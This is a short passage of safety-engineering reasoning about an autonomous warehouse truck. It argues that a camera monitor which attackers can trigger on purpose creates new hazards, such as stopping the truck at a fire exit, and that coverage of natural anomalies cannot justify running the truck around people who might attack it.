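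The designers would still keep the monitor for glare and dirt, as long as it doesn't give the attacker a new way to attack. A visitor who can make the monitor reject a picture can stop the truck. A stop in an aisle only delays a delivery, but a stop in front of a fire exit could trap people, so the hazard analysis has to include false alarms that someone causes on purpose.

If the truck had no bumper and travelled at 20 kilometres an hour, the argument that it is safe against an attack by a visitor would have no support left. The designers would have to keep visitors away from the truck or add a protection that doesn't depend on the camera. Until they did, the 90 per cent coverage of natural anomalies couldn't justify running the truck among people who might attack it.
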